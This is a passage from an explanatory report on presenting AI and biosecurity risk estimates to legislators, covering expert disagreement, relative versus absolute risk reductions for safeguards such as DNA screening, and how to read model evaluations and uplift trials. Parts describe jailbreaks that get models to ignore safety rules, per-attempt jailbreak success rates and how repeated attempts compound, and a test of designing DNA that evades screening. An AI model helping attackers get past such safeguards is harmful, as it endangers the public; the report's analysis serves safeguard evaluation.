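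The method may also help to locate a disagreement. Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities are 25% and 0.1% could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody can tell whether this is true of the real groups that gave those estimates, because the researchers didn't ask them. Lohn thinks it is unlikely, given the reasons the groups gave.

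However, three numbers are harder to use than one, and policymakers still need a single probability to rank safeguards by absolute risk reduction. Lohn's formula for calculating that probability also gives unreasonable results at the extremes. For example, an expert who assigns 1% to evidence for a catastrophe, 0% to evidence against it and 99% to ignorance would get a probability of 100%.

Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. If they represent evidence against a catastrophe, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, which is doubtful when they have read the same papers. Lohn concedes that the techniques can give strange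 results and that experts would still be quantifying the unknowable.

A hurried legislator could also easily mistake Adviser B's "Plausibility of 85%" for an 85% chance, when it means that B can rule out very little. Lohn expects large Plausibility figures to encourage stronger policies, which would be a poor outcome if it happened because legislators misread the figures.

Lohn's practical advice avoids most of these problems. Policymakers should keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Experts can answer these last two questions in words.

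### Probability and confidence

Intelligence agencies already separate how likely something is from how strong their evidence is. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a building in Syria was certainly part of a nuclear weapons programme. Hayden nevertheless gave the judgment "low confidence" because analysts couldn't find the rest of the programme, and Bush decided not to attack.

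Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, use this case to show that probability and confidence can vary independently. They also argue that "confidence" covers how reliable the available evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how far new information might change the estimate.

They tested whether these distinctions matter to 223 national security officials at the US National War College. The officials read about decisions such as whether to raid a compound that might hold hostages. The chance that the hostages were there was either 60% or 75%, and the researchers separately varied the three aspects of confidence. Support for acting rose when the probability was higher, when there was less disagreement, and when there was less prospect of learning more. The effect of reliable evidence narrowly missed statistical significance.

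The next table shows how strongly officials agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that decision makers should gather more information first.

| | Analysts' estimate could change substantially | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Analysts mostly agree | 5.2 | 4.3 |

Officials were noticeably more ready to decide only when the analysts agreed and had little more to learn. These cases were also hypothetical, but the officials responded sensibly to quite abstract information, so briefers needn't leave out such information for fear of confusing people.

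Narayanan and Kapoor cite this research and say that AI extinction forecasts lack strong evidence and agreement. The prospect of learning more is a separate consideration that bears on whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that an estimate can be speculative and disputed and still be unlikely to improve in time. In that case, weak evidence is no reason to delay.

New evidence may not soon settle some of the disagreement over AI risk, so a legislature that waits for forecasters to agree could wait a long time. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together worried and sceptical forecasters, who looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that would bring their views closer. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap between their estimates by only about 1 percentage point, out of roughly 20.

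*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes some consensus among risk scientists in favour of labelling each probability according to whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. The label describes the available knowledge, not the analysts' competence, so an estimate from a careful study should still be labelled "weak" if the subject has little data. Analysts can also give a range, such as 25% to 50%, when a single figure would be too precise.

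Labeling the strength of knowledge behind an estimate matters most when the probability is low. In *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, the risk scientist Aven calls food safe only if the judged probability of harm is small enough and the knowledge behind that judgment is strong enough. By that standard, an estimate labeled "0.1%, weak knowledge" would not show that an AI system is safe.

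### The chance that the argument is wrong

An estimate normally assumes that the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

overall risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that, if it does, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the risk. The one in a billion is negligible by comparison, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's estimate.

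Assuming that only one in a thousand papers is flawed is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even in hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

The correction is huge in relative terms but adds only one in a million to the absolute probability. Whether that matters depends on the stakes. Ord and colleagues would ignore an extra one in a million chance of a house fire, but not the same chance of a billion deaths, which equals 1,000 expected deaths.

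A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the report says. Ord and colleagues answer that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Correcting a moderate estimate for possible flaws hardly changes it. In their example, 10% becomes 10.001%.

That example assumes that flaws are unlikely, which is hard to justify for arguments about extinction from AI. If someone gives a 10% risk, but there is an even chance that the argument fails and the risk is then 1%, the overall figure is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%. If a sceptic says one in a million, with a 5% chance of being wrong and a 1% risk in that case, the overall figure is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the sceptic's estimate. Here, allowing for error lowers the high estimate and raises the low one, bringing them much closer together.

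The formula can't correct a poor estimate, because the risk if the argument is flawed is itself a guess. The formula is most useful for checking very small numbers. An expert who tells a committee that the risk is one in a million is also claiming to be almost certainly right about how AI will develop, and the committee can ask what justifies that confidence.

### Reporting a split among experts

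When experts disagree, an average can describe a view that none of them holds. After spending eight weeks on each other's arguments, the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project still had medians of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The midpoint is about 10%, while the geometric mean, which averages ratios instead of differences, is about 1.5%. A briefer could call either figure "the average", but the two would give a legislator quite different impressions of the risk, and neither would show that there were two camps.

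*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a similar divide, in which experts who see AI as a controllable tool give low estimates and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent give high ones. An estimate in the middle matches neither group's view.

It is better to report each group separately, with its median and a range. The figures below are estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, which Narayanan and Kapoor take from the tournament. In each group, a quarter of the estimates were at or below the first figure and a quarter were at or above the last.

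| Group | Lower quarter | Median | Upper quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Unlike the medians, the ranges show that at least a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower figure than the typical superforecaster. Saying "AI experts think the risk is 3%" would therefore misrepresent many of them.

A range such as "between 1% and 10%" could describe one expert who can't be more precise, or two confident experts who disagree. Visschers (2017), in *Judgments under uncertainty*, distinguishes between uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge and uncertainty due to conflicting knowledge. A briefer should say which kind of uncertainty a range describes.

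The groups should reflect what people know about. In late 2005, researchers asked people at a conference on avian flu for the chance that the virus would start spreading efficiently between humans within three years. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *U.S. Unlikely To Have Enough Vaccines To Stop Avian Flu Pandemic* (2006), the median was 15% among 19 medical experts and 60% among 17 experts in other fields. The midpoint, 37.5%, is more than double the medical experts' figure. *Communicating Uncertainty* suggests that the other experts saw how worried the medical experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. The medical experts were alarmed by a much lower probability because they expected the disease to kill about 15% of the people it infected. Legislators could make the same mistake when they see that AI researchers are worried.

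After the numbers, a briefing should give each side's main reason. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI from a popular podcast. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, such as how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. They seldom disagreed about present facts.

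The Forecasting Research Institute found that sceptics of AI risk expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. A legislator can question reasons like these. When President Obama's advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a particular compound at 95% and 60%, he asked why they differed. Friedman and Zeckhauser report that the official who had said 60% was wary of circumstantial evidence after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons.

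### When new evidence changes the estimates

Reporting changes in estimates has the same pitfalls as reporting the estimates themselves. Hickman imagines two people, one who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both become more worried after AI helps someone carry out a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day.

| | Before | After | Relative change | Absolute change |
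|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1,000 times as high | 0.0999 percentage points |
| Second person | 10% | 10.2% | 1.02 times as high | 0.2 percentage points |

The sceptic's estimate rose a thousandfold (Hickman mistakenly says tenfold). The pessimist's hardly changed in relative terms but moved twice as far in percentage points. A briefing could accurately say either "Sceptic now a thousand times more worried" or "sceptic moved less than the pessimist", so it should give both people's estimates from before and after.

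A rise in one person's estimate from one in a million to one in a thousand probably matters more for policy than a rise in another's from 10% to 10.2%. The first may justify measures that the lower estimate did not, while the second supports much the same measures as before.

According to Hickman, the two people reacted differently because only the first was surprised. The first had given such an attack a 1% chance, and the second 80%. But the first person's estimates are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, gives a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, which is ten times the person's original estimate for extinction by every route. Either that estimate was too low or the reaction to the attack was too strong. A committee can check an expert's very small estimate the same way, by asking which events would raise it, by how much, and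 how likely those events are.

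## Reporting how much a safeguard lowers the risk

Legislators who disagree about the size of a danger may still have to vote on a safeguard against it. To do so, they need estimates of the risk with and without the safeguard. Forecasters of AI risk rarely give both, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) gives both for epidemics.

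The researchers asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants gave one estimate without special assumptions, then others that assumed particular AI capabilities and safeguards.

| What the experts assumed | Median chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
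| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row combines three safeguards. AI developers keep their models' weights private, so nobody can download a model and remove its protections. They also defend the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Major economies require companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen their customers and orders. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is the combined effect of all three, so a campaigner for DNA screening can't attribute it to screening alone.

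The word "baseline" can cause confusion here because there are two. The baseline is 0.3% for the effect of AI and 1.25% for the effect of the safeguards, which is the risk if AI has the capability and nobody adds safeguards.

### One forecast in every format

| Format | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | 0.4 ÷ 1.25 | 0.32 |
| Relative risk reduction | 0.85 ÷ 1.25 | 68% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 1.25 − 0.4 | 0.85 percentage points a year |
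| Expected frequency | 125 in 10,000 falls to 40 in 10,000 | 85 fewer in 10,000 |
| Years of safeguards per epidemic averted | 1 ÷ 0.0085 | About 118 |
| Share of the AI-caused increase removed | 0.85 ÷ (1.25 − 0.3) | 89% |
| Chance of a year without such an epidemic | 100% − risk | 98.75% rises to 99.6% |
| Expected deaths averted | 0.0085 × 100,000 | At least 850 a year |

The 10,000 in the expected frequency are imaginary versions of the year 2028, not people. The figure of 118 years holds only if the safeguards lower the risk by the same amount every year, although the experts forecast the risk for only one year.

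An advocate of the package would probably say it "removes 89% of the danger AI adds" or "cuts the risk by more than two-thirds". An opponent would say it "lowers the risk by less than one percentage point" or "we would need 118 years of regulation to prevent one epidemic". All four statements fit the same forecasts. Relative reductions persuaded people more than absolute ones in the medical trials, which suggests the advocate's figures would be more persuasive.

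Each side could also use the other's format. The opponent could point out that even with every safeguard in place, the risk would be a third higher than the 0.3% baseline. The advocate could cite the 850 deaths, an absolute figure that sounds much larger than 0.85 percentage points. To let legislators check all of these claims, a briefer should define the event and give three risks for 2028: 0.3% with no special assumptions, 1.25% if AI gains the capability, and 0.4% if AI gains the capability but the package is in place.

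The 89% is the weakest figure in the table because it rests on the assumptions that all risk above 0.3% comes from AI and that the safeguards reduce only that part. But DNA screening would also stop some attackers who never use AI. Suppose screening alone would lower the risk without AI from 0.3% to 0.2%. AI would then add 0.2 percentage points with the safeguards in place, compared with 0.95 without them, so the package would have removed 79% of AI's contribution. The 68% doesn't have this problem, because it covers the risk from all causes.

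### Group medians and individual experts

The 68% comes from comparing two group medians, and the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. The reduction calculated from the medians can therefore differ greatly from the reduction a typical expert expects. An example with three invented experts shows how large the difference can be.

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Relative reduction | Absolute reduction |
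|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% | 0.1 points |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.0% | 20% | 0.25 points |
| Expert C | 4.0% | 0.2% | 95% | 3.8 points |
| Median of the column | 1.25% | 0.4% | 20% | 0.25 points |

The medians in the first two columns match those in the real study, and comparing them suggests a cut of 68%, or 0.85 percentage points. But two of the three experts expect a cut of only 20%, and the median absolute reduction is 0.25 percentage points. The real experts may have agreed much more closely than these three, but the published medians don't show whether they did.

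The remedy is to calculate each person's reduction first and then take the median. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same method in its mid-2026 panel to find the share of all catastrophic risk that experts attribute to AI. A briefer who doesn't have the individual answers should write "the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%", not "experts expect a 68% reduction".

These figures are also forecasts about hypothetical worlds, not measurements of a policy's effect. In a world where major economies all require DNA screening, governments may already be alarmed about epidemics and have taken other precautions. If the experts pictured such a world, part of the drop to 0.4% comes from those precautions.

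People's views may not change as their conditional forecasts imply. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. The experts had forecast that the risk would rise to about 1.5% if this happened. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar event in 2028, the median was 0.3% (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The two surveys asked different people, so this is only weak evidence.

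### The case for relative figures

Relative figures have an advantage when forecasters disagree about the baseline. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. If both groups accepted that a safeguard would cut the risk by 68%, the absolute reduction would be 0.0034 percentage points for someone at 0.005% and 0.68 percentage points for someone at 1%. A briefer who reports only one absolute reduction implicitly favors one baseline over the others.

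Medical researchers rely on relative effects for a similar reason. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, generally advises combining trials using relative measures, because these tend to vary less between trials.

Two large studies support this. *Empirical evidence about inconsistency among studies in a pair‐wise meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Turner and Higgins, 2015) examined 3,873 meta-analyses (statistical combinations of several trials) of outcomes that either happen or don't. On average, trials disagreed most when the researchers expressed the results as absolute differences. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 64,929 meta-analyses. It used I², a statistic that estimates how much of the variation between trials' results reflects real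 differences instead of chance. The absolute measure was noticeably less consistent than the relative ones in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and noticeably more consistent in only 10% to 15%.

Both studies drew on Cochrane's database, so they overlap. Critics have argued that the usual tests detect inconsistency more readily in absolute differences than in odds ratios, a kind of relative measure. Zhao and colleagues present their results as supporting evidence, not proof. Even if relative effects are steadier on average, those of many treatments still change from group to group.

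For AI misuse there is a more direct argument, which follows from how analysts build their estimates. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate the harm from each type of attack as follows:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If a safeguard halves the chance that an attack succeeds and changes nothing else, it halves the expected harm, whether attackers try once a decade or a thousand times a year. Analysts who disagree about the number of would-be attackers can still agree on this relative reduction.

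Anterola and colleagues also use relative figures for the way a developer releases a model. They set the harm from a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers at 1. Restricting access to trusted customers gives a number below 1, and publishing the weights can give a number above 1, because people can then copy the model and remove its protections. Agreement on a proportion is useful only if there are good grounds for it, and they consider the evidence on release conditions the weakest part of their model. Their numbers for cyberattacks are their own illustrative assumptions, and for biological attacks they found the evidence too thin to propose a threshold.

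### What a 68% cut is worth

Suppose three experts accept the 68% but start from different baselines.

| Annual risk without the safeguards | Annual risk with them | Absolute reduction | Years per epidemic averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0032% | 0.0068 percentage points | About 14,700 |
| 1% | 0.32% | 0.68 percentage points | About 147 |
| 10% | 3.2% | 6.8 percentage points | About 15 |

The benefit in the last row is a thousand times the benefit in the first. A legislature might reasonably reject an expensive package if the risk without it is 0.01%, but adopt it at once if that risk is 10%. Even with the package, the risk in the last row is 3.2%, more than three times the risk in the middle row without safeguards.

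Alonso-Coello and colleagues advise applying a relative effect to a stated baseline, which keeps the advantages of both formats. When the baseline is uncertain, the absolute reduction should come with a range. *Incorporating uncertainty in the baseline risk*, a study of 3,128 medical meta-analyses, measured how much wider that range becomes when uncertainty in the baseline is included. The median increase was 8 per 1,000 participants. The range widened most where the baseline was low or imprecise, and estimates of catastrophic AI risk are usually both.

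A briefer could write: "The package would cut the risk by about two-thirds. That is 0.7 percentage points a year if the risk without it is 1%, and 0.003 points if it is 0.005%." Legislators can then see that their real disagreement is about the risk without the package.

The proportion itself may also change with the baseline. One expert may give a high estimate because of a large number of clumsy attackers, and another because of a few skilled and patient ones. Safeguards may work much better against the first kind. Suppose DNA companies refuse 68% of dangerous orders and an attacker can simply try again:

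chance that at least one of n orders gets through = 1 − 0.68^n

If screening stops 68% of dangerous orders, someone who places one order has a 32% chance of getting it through. The chance of getting at least one through is 69% with three orders and 85% with five, so screening lowers the chance of success by only 15% for someone who makes five attempts. The calculation assumes that refusals are unrelated to one another and that nobody calls the police after the first one. Calling the police would make screening much more effective. A company that has found its screening blocks 68% of dangerous orders has not shown that the screening cuts the risk by 68%.

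A similar gap appears when an attacker has a choice of routes. Anterola and colleagues describe a hacker who can get into a network either by tricking an employee with a fake email or by exploiting a flaw in the software. If we invent chances of 30% and 20% for these routes and assume they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. A filter that halves the chance of success by fake email lowers this to 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 32%. The filter's maker could advertise a 50% cut in successful email attacks, but the risk of a break-in falls by about 27%.

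### Combining safeguards

Governments and developers usually want several safeguards at once, and it is tempting to add up the percentages. If one safeguard cuts a risk by 50% and another by 40%, the total looks like 90%. But the second safeguard can act only on the risk that the first one leaves. Starting from a risk of 1%, the first lowers it to 0.5%, and the second removes 40% of that, leaving 0.3%. The combined cut is 70%:

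combined reduction = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.7

Adding percentage reductions fails more obviously with three safeguards that each halve the risk. The sum is an impossible 150%, while the correct reduction is 87.5% if the safeguards are independent.

The safeguards are "independent" here if the second stops the same share of the attacks that get past the first as it would of all attacks. If they aren't, the answer changes.

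| Which attacks the two safeguards stop | Combined cut | What remains of a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| The second stops only attacks that the first would stop anyway | 50% | 0.5% |
| Independent | 70% | 0.3% |
| Each stops attacks that the other would miss | 90% | 0.1% |

Adding the percentages is correct only in the last row. That row might apply to one safeguard against accidents and another against terrorism, since few events would involve both.

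AI safeguards may well not be independent of each other. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers future models that could help attackers plan an operation, including how to get around DNA screening. Someone who jailbreaks such a model has defeated one safeguard and gained help against the next. Suppose screening stops 40% of attackers in general, but only 20% of those who have a jailbroken model. If the jailbreak defences cut the risk by 50% and everyone who gets past them has the model's help, the combined cut is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60%, rather than the 70% it would be if the safeguards were independent.

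Multiplying still gives the right answer if the second figure describes the attacks that get past the first safeguard. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack with several stages this way, so each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. When an official says that screening "stops 40%", a legislator should therefore ask whether that means 40% of all attackers or 40% of those who already have a capable model.

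Safeguards can also achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. If an attacker refused by one of two DNA suppliers will go to the other, screening at only one prevents nothing, but screening at both may prevent a great deal.

RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) compared voluntary guidelines, a rule for laboratories that receive EU research money, and a law covering the whole EU. It estimated net benefits of €193 million, €1.1 billion and €4.6 billion a year respectively. Benefits rose faster than coverage, partly because wider screening leaves evaders fewer suppliers. An official who measured the effect of a small voluntary scheme and scaled it up in proportion to coverage would therefore underestimate the law's effect.

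### Costs and side effects

The largest side effect of DNA screening is on legitimate science. RAND Europe counted as costs the research that screening would delay, alter, stop or drive out of the EU, and compliance by companies and laboratories. It counted as benefits the harm that screening would avoid, such as deaths and agricultural losses. Because both are in euros per year, legislators can subtract the costs from the benefits.

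RAND Europe estimates the return on the EU-wide law at roughly €6 of avoided losses for each €1 spent. Given the net benefit of €4.6 billion, this implies costs of about €0.9 billion a year and benefits of about €5.5 billion. Both the ratio and the net benefit are worth reporting because they can give different impressions. If costs were twice as high, the ratio would fall by half, from 6 to 3, but the net benefit would fall by only a fifth, to about €3.7 billion.

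A ratio alone also hides the scale of a policy. A scheme that returns €10 for each €1, but can usefully spend only €1 million, produces €9 million in net benefits. The EU-wide law would produce about 500 times that net benefit, at a worse ratio.

With a benefit-to-cost ratio of 6, the law would break even at one-sixth of the epidemic risk that the researchers assumed, if its benefits are proportional to that risk. At one-tenth of the assumed risk, the benefits would be about €0.55 billion and the law would lose nearly €0.4 billion a year. The sixfold margin is small compared with the 200-fold spread among forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey, although that survey covered a narrower set of harms. RAND Europe describes its assumptions as conservative and expects actual compliance costs to be lower. Sentinel Bio, which commissioned the study, funds work on biosecurity.

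A British analysis reached the same conclusion with a lower estimate of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite it in *Competitive Compliance* and expect broadly similar results in the United States. Senators from both parties there have introduced a bill that would require screening by every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The gap between £3.50 and €6 doesn't show that screening works better in the EU, since the analyses cover different markets and may value harms differently.

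Some side effects are themselves risks to life, and these are clearest when counted in deaths. If the package in the epidemic study averts 850 expected deaths a year but causes 50 by delaying vaccine research, the net benefit is 800 expected deaths averted a year. If a briefer converts deaths into money, legislators need to know the dollar value assigned to each death. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths a year with about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. A lower value would make every safeguard look less worthwhile.

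### Cost per unit of risk removed

The counterpart of the number needed to treat can be the cost of preventing one event instead of a number of years. Another option is the cost of lowering the risk by one basis point, which is a hundredth of a percentage point.

The epidemic package lowers the annual risk by 85 basis points. If it cost a hypothetical $1 billion a year, an adviser could state the same cost-effectiveness in three ways.

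| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per basis point of annual risk removed | $1 billion ÷ 85 | $12 million |
| Cost per epidemic averted | $1 billion ÷ 0.0085 | $118 billion |
| Cost per expected death averted | $1 billion ÷ 850 | At most $1.2 million |

An opponent would quote the $118 billion, which sounds extravagant if one forgets that each of those epidemics kills at least 100,000 people. The cost per death is the easiest figure to compare with other public spending, such as spending on road safety. The cost per basis point is useful for ranking safeguards that address the same event, and putting them side by side would also help officials notice differences in scale.

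The value of removing one basis point of risk, however, depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a value of life at which a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of dying, or $1,000 per basis point. If a catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States, removing one basis point of that risk would be worth about $340 billion to them. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, one basis point is 10 expected deaths, worth about $100 million at the same rate. Ranking safeguards against both events by cost per basis point would treat these two reductions as equally valuable.

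By that standard, the epidemic package is a bargain at $12 million per basis point, but this again depends on the baseline. If the risk without safeguards were 0.01% instead of 1.25%, a 68% cut would remove only 0.68 basis points, at about $1.5 billion per basis point, and the package would cost far more than it was worth.

Jones calculates that if AI carries a 1% risk of death arising over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. Twenty years at 5% adds up to one year's GDP, which is roughly what people would pay to remove the entire risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning would support about 0.5% of GDP a year. A briefer who quotes only the 5% leaves out the absolute risk reduction, which a legislature needs to estimate.

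It is hard to estimate how much a safeguard lowers the risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a review of ways to decide how much to pay for such reductions, rates randomized trials as impossible and direct estimates of the reduction in risk as feasible "with effort". It recommends estimating intermediate outputs, which for an AI safeguard might be the share of jailbreaks that fail or of dangerous DNA orders that companies refuse. These are much easier to measure, but converting a cost per jailbreak blocked into a cost per basis point of risk requires an estimate of how many of those jailbreaks would have led to an epidemic. Legislators should be more interested in how an estimate was reached than in the estimate itself, as one participant was in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*, an online discussion that priced reductions in existential risk.

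The order in which a government buys safeguards also affects their cost-effectiveness. Suppose the two independent safeguards that cut a 1% risk by 50% and 40% cost $100 million a year each. On its own, the first removes 50 basis points of risk at $2 million per basis point, and the second removes 40 at $2.5 million. Once the first is in place, the second removes only 20, at $5 million per basis point. A committee that has already funded the first safeguard should use the $5 million figure to decide whether to add the second.

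## Reporting the results of model evaluations

The figures for AI risks and safeguards so far have come mostly from people's judgement. In model evaluations, researchers count what models, or people using them, do. The results are therefore some of the firmest numbers in an AI briefing, though they are never counts of the catastrophe itself.

### From a test result to a harm

Before an AI model contributes to a catastrophic attack, someone has to attempt the attack, get help from the model, succeed, and cause enormous harm by succeeding. An evaluation usually measures one link in this chain. In the simplest calculation, the links multiply, as in Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm:

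expected catastrophes per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × chance that a success causes a catastrophe

The model's help comes in through the second factor, which is an average over attackers who have that help and attackers who don't.

For decades, engineers have calculated the risk of a catastrophic failure by splitting it into smaller events and estimating the probability of each. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this method to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors. They think it suits AI less well, because it assumes that analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail.

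Suppose that two groups a year attempt some attack, 5% of attempts succeed, and one success in ten causes a catastrophe. On average, that would cause one catastrophe per century. Researchers then find that a new model doubles volunteers' success rate at the task, from 5% to 10%. The table shows how this could change the risk.

| What the model changes | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Chance that a success causes a catastrophe | Catastrophes per century |
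|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5% | 10% | 1 |
| Success doubles for every attacker | 2 | 10% | 10% | 2 |
| Success doubles for the 30% of attackers who get the model's help | 2 | 6.5% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Success doubles, but the extra successes come from less skilled attackers | 2 | 10% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Success doubles, and twice as many people try | 4 | 10% | 10% | 4 |

"Twice as likely to succeed" accurately describes the trial result in each of the last four rows, yet the risk rises by 20% in one of them and by 300% in another. The risk doubles only if every attacker gets the same benefit and the other links don't change. The 6% is an average across the ten attackers in 100 who succeed. The five who would have succeeded anyway cause a catastrophe 10% of the time, while the five additional ones cause one 2% of the time.

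Jackson and colleagues criticise some simpler models of cyber risk for treating the links as independent. They see more promise in Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how each event changes the chances of the others. However, experts find it hard to supply all the probabilities these networks need.

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, a model it released in 2025, one test required models to design DNA that would both assemble correctly and get past suppliers' screening. Every model managed one or the other, but none managed both. Multiplying the two success rates, as if the steps were independent, would have predicted some complete successes.

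Other tests measure whether an attacker gets help at all. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with biological weapons at 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. But an attacker can keep trying, as with refused DNA orders. The next table shows the chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

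| Attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 6.2% | 2.1 | 3 percentage points |
| 10 | 25% | 47% | 1.9 | 22 percentage points |
| 50 | 77% | 96% | 1.2 | 19 percentage points |

One model's safeguards fail about twice as often per attempt as the other's, but an attacker who kept trying would probably get past either. These figures would overstate the attacker's chance of success if the developer bans people after a few attempts, and understate it if attackers learn from their failures. One successful jailbreak would also provide much less help than a real attacker would need.

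### Reading an uplift trial

An uplift trial compares people who have access to a model with people who don't. In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly divide 200 volunteers into two equal groups and give everyone the same task. Five of the 100 without the model succeed, compared with ten of the 100 with it.

The group with the model was "twice as likely" to succeed as the unaided group, or did better by "5 percentage points". Both descriptions are correct, but neither shows how much luck could have contributed. If three more people had succeeded unaided and two fewer with the model, the groups would have tied.

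A 95% confidence interval gives an idea of the uncertainty. Researchers calculate it by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For the difference:

5 ± 100 × 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 100 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 100) = 5 ± 7.3, or about −2 to +12 percentage points

For a ratio, the usual method multiplies and divides by an error factor:

error factor = exp(1.96 × √(1/5 − 1/100 + 1/10 − 1/100)) = 2.8

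2 ÷ 2.8 = 0.7, and 2 × 2.8 = 5.6

Both intervals include no effect (a difference of 0 or a ratio of 1). The developer could therefore report "no statistically significant uplift" while a critic reports that the model "doubles the success rate", and neither would be lying. But the trial is compatible with a model that makes success more than five times as likely, so a regulator shouldn't take the developer's statement as evidence of safety.

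A trial with 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates would narrow the intervals to 1.4–2.8 times for the relative figure and about 3–7 percentage points for the absolute figure. Researchers need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 5% to 10%.

A briefing could give a regulator the result like this: "Five of 100 volunteers with only the internet completed the task, compared with 10 of 100 who also had the model. The model's true effect could plausibly be anything from lowering the success rate by 2 percentage points to raising it by 12. In relative terms, the success rate with the model could be 0.7 to 5.6 times the rate without it. The trial is too small to show whether the model helps." The regulator also needs to know what counted as success, what training the volunteers had, how long they worked, and whether the model had its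 usual safeguards, because a trial without them measures what the model could contribute to an attack rather than what the public can get from it.

Evaluators often leave out estimates of uncertainty. In the studies of AI hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of the results had no estimate of how much they might vary.

### Published uplift trials

Few developers had published uplift trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists a trial for only one of them, Anthropic.

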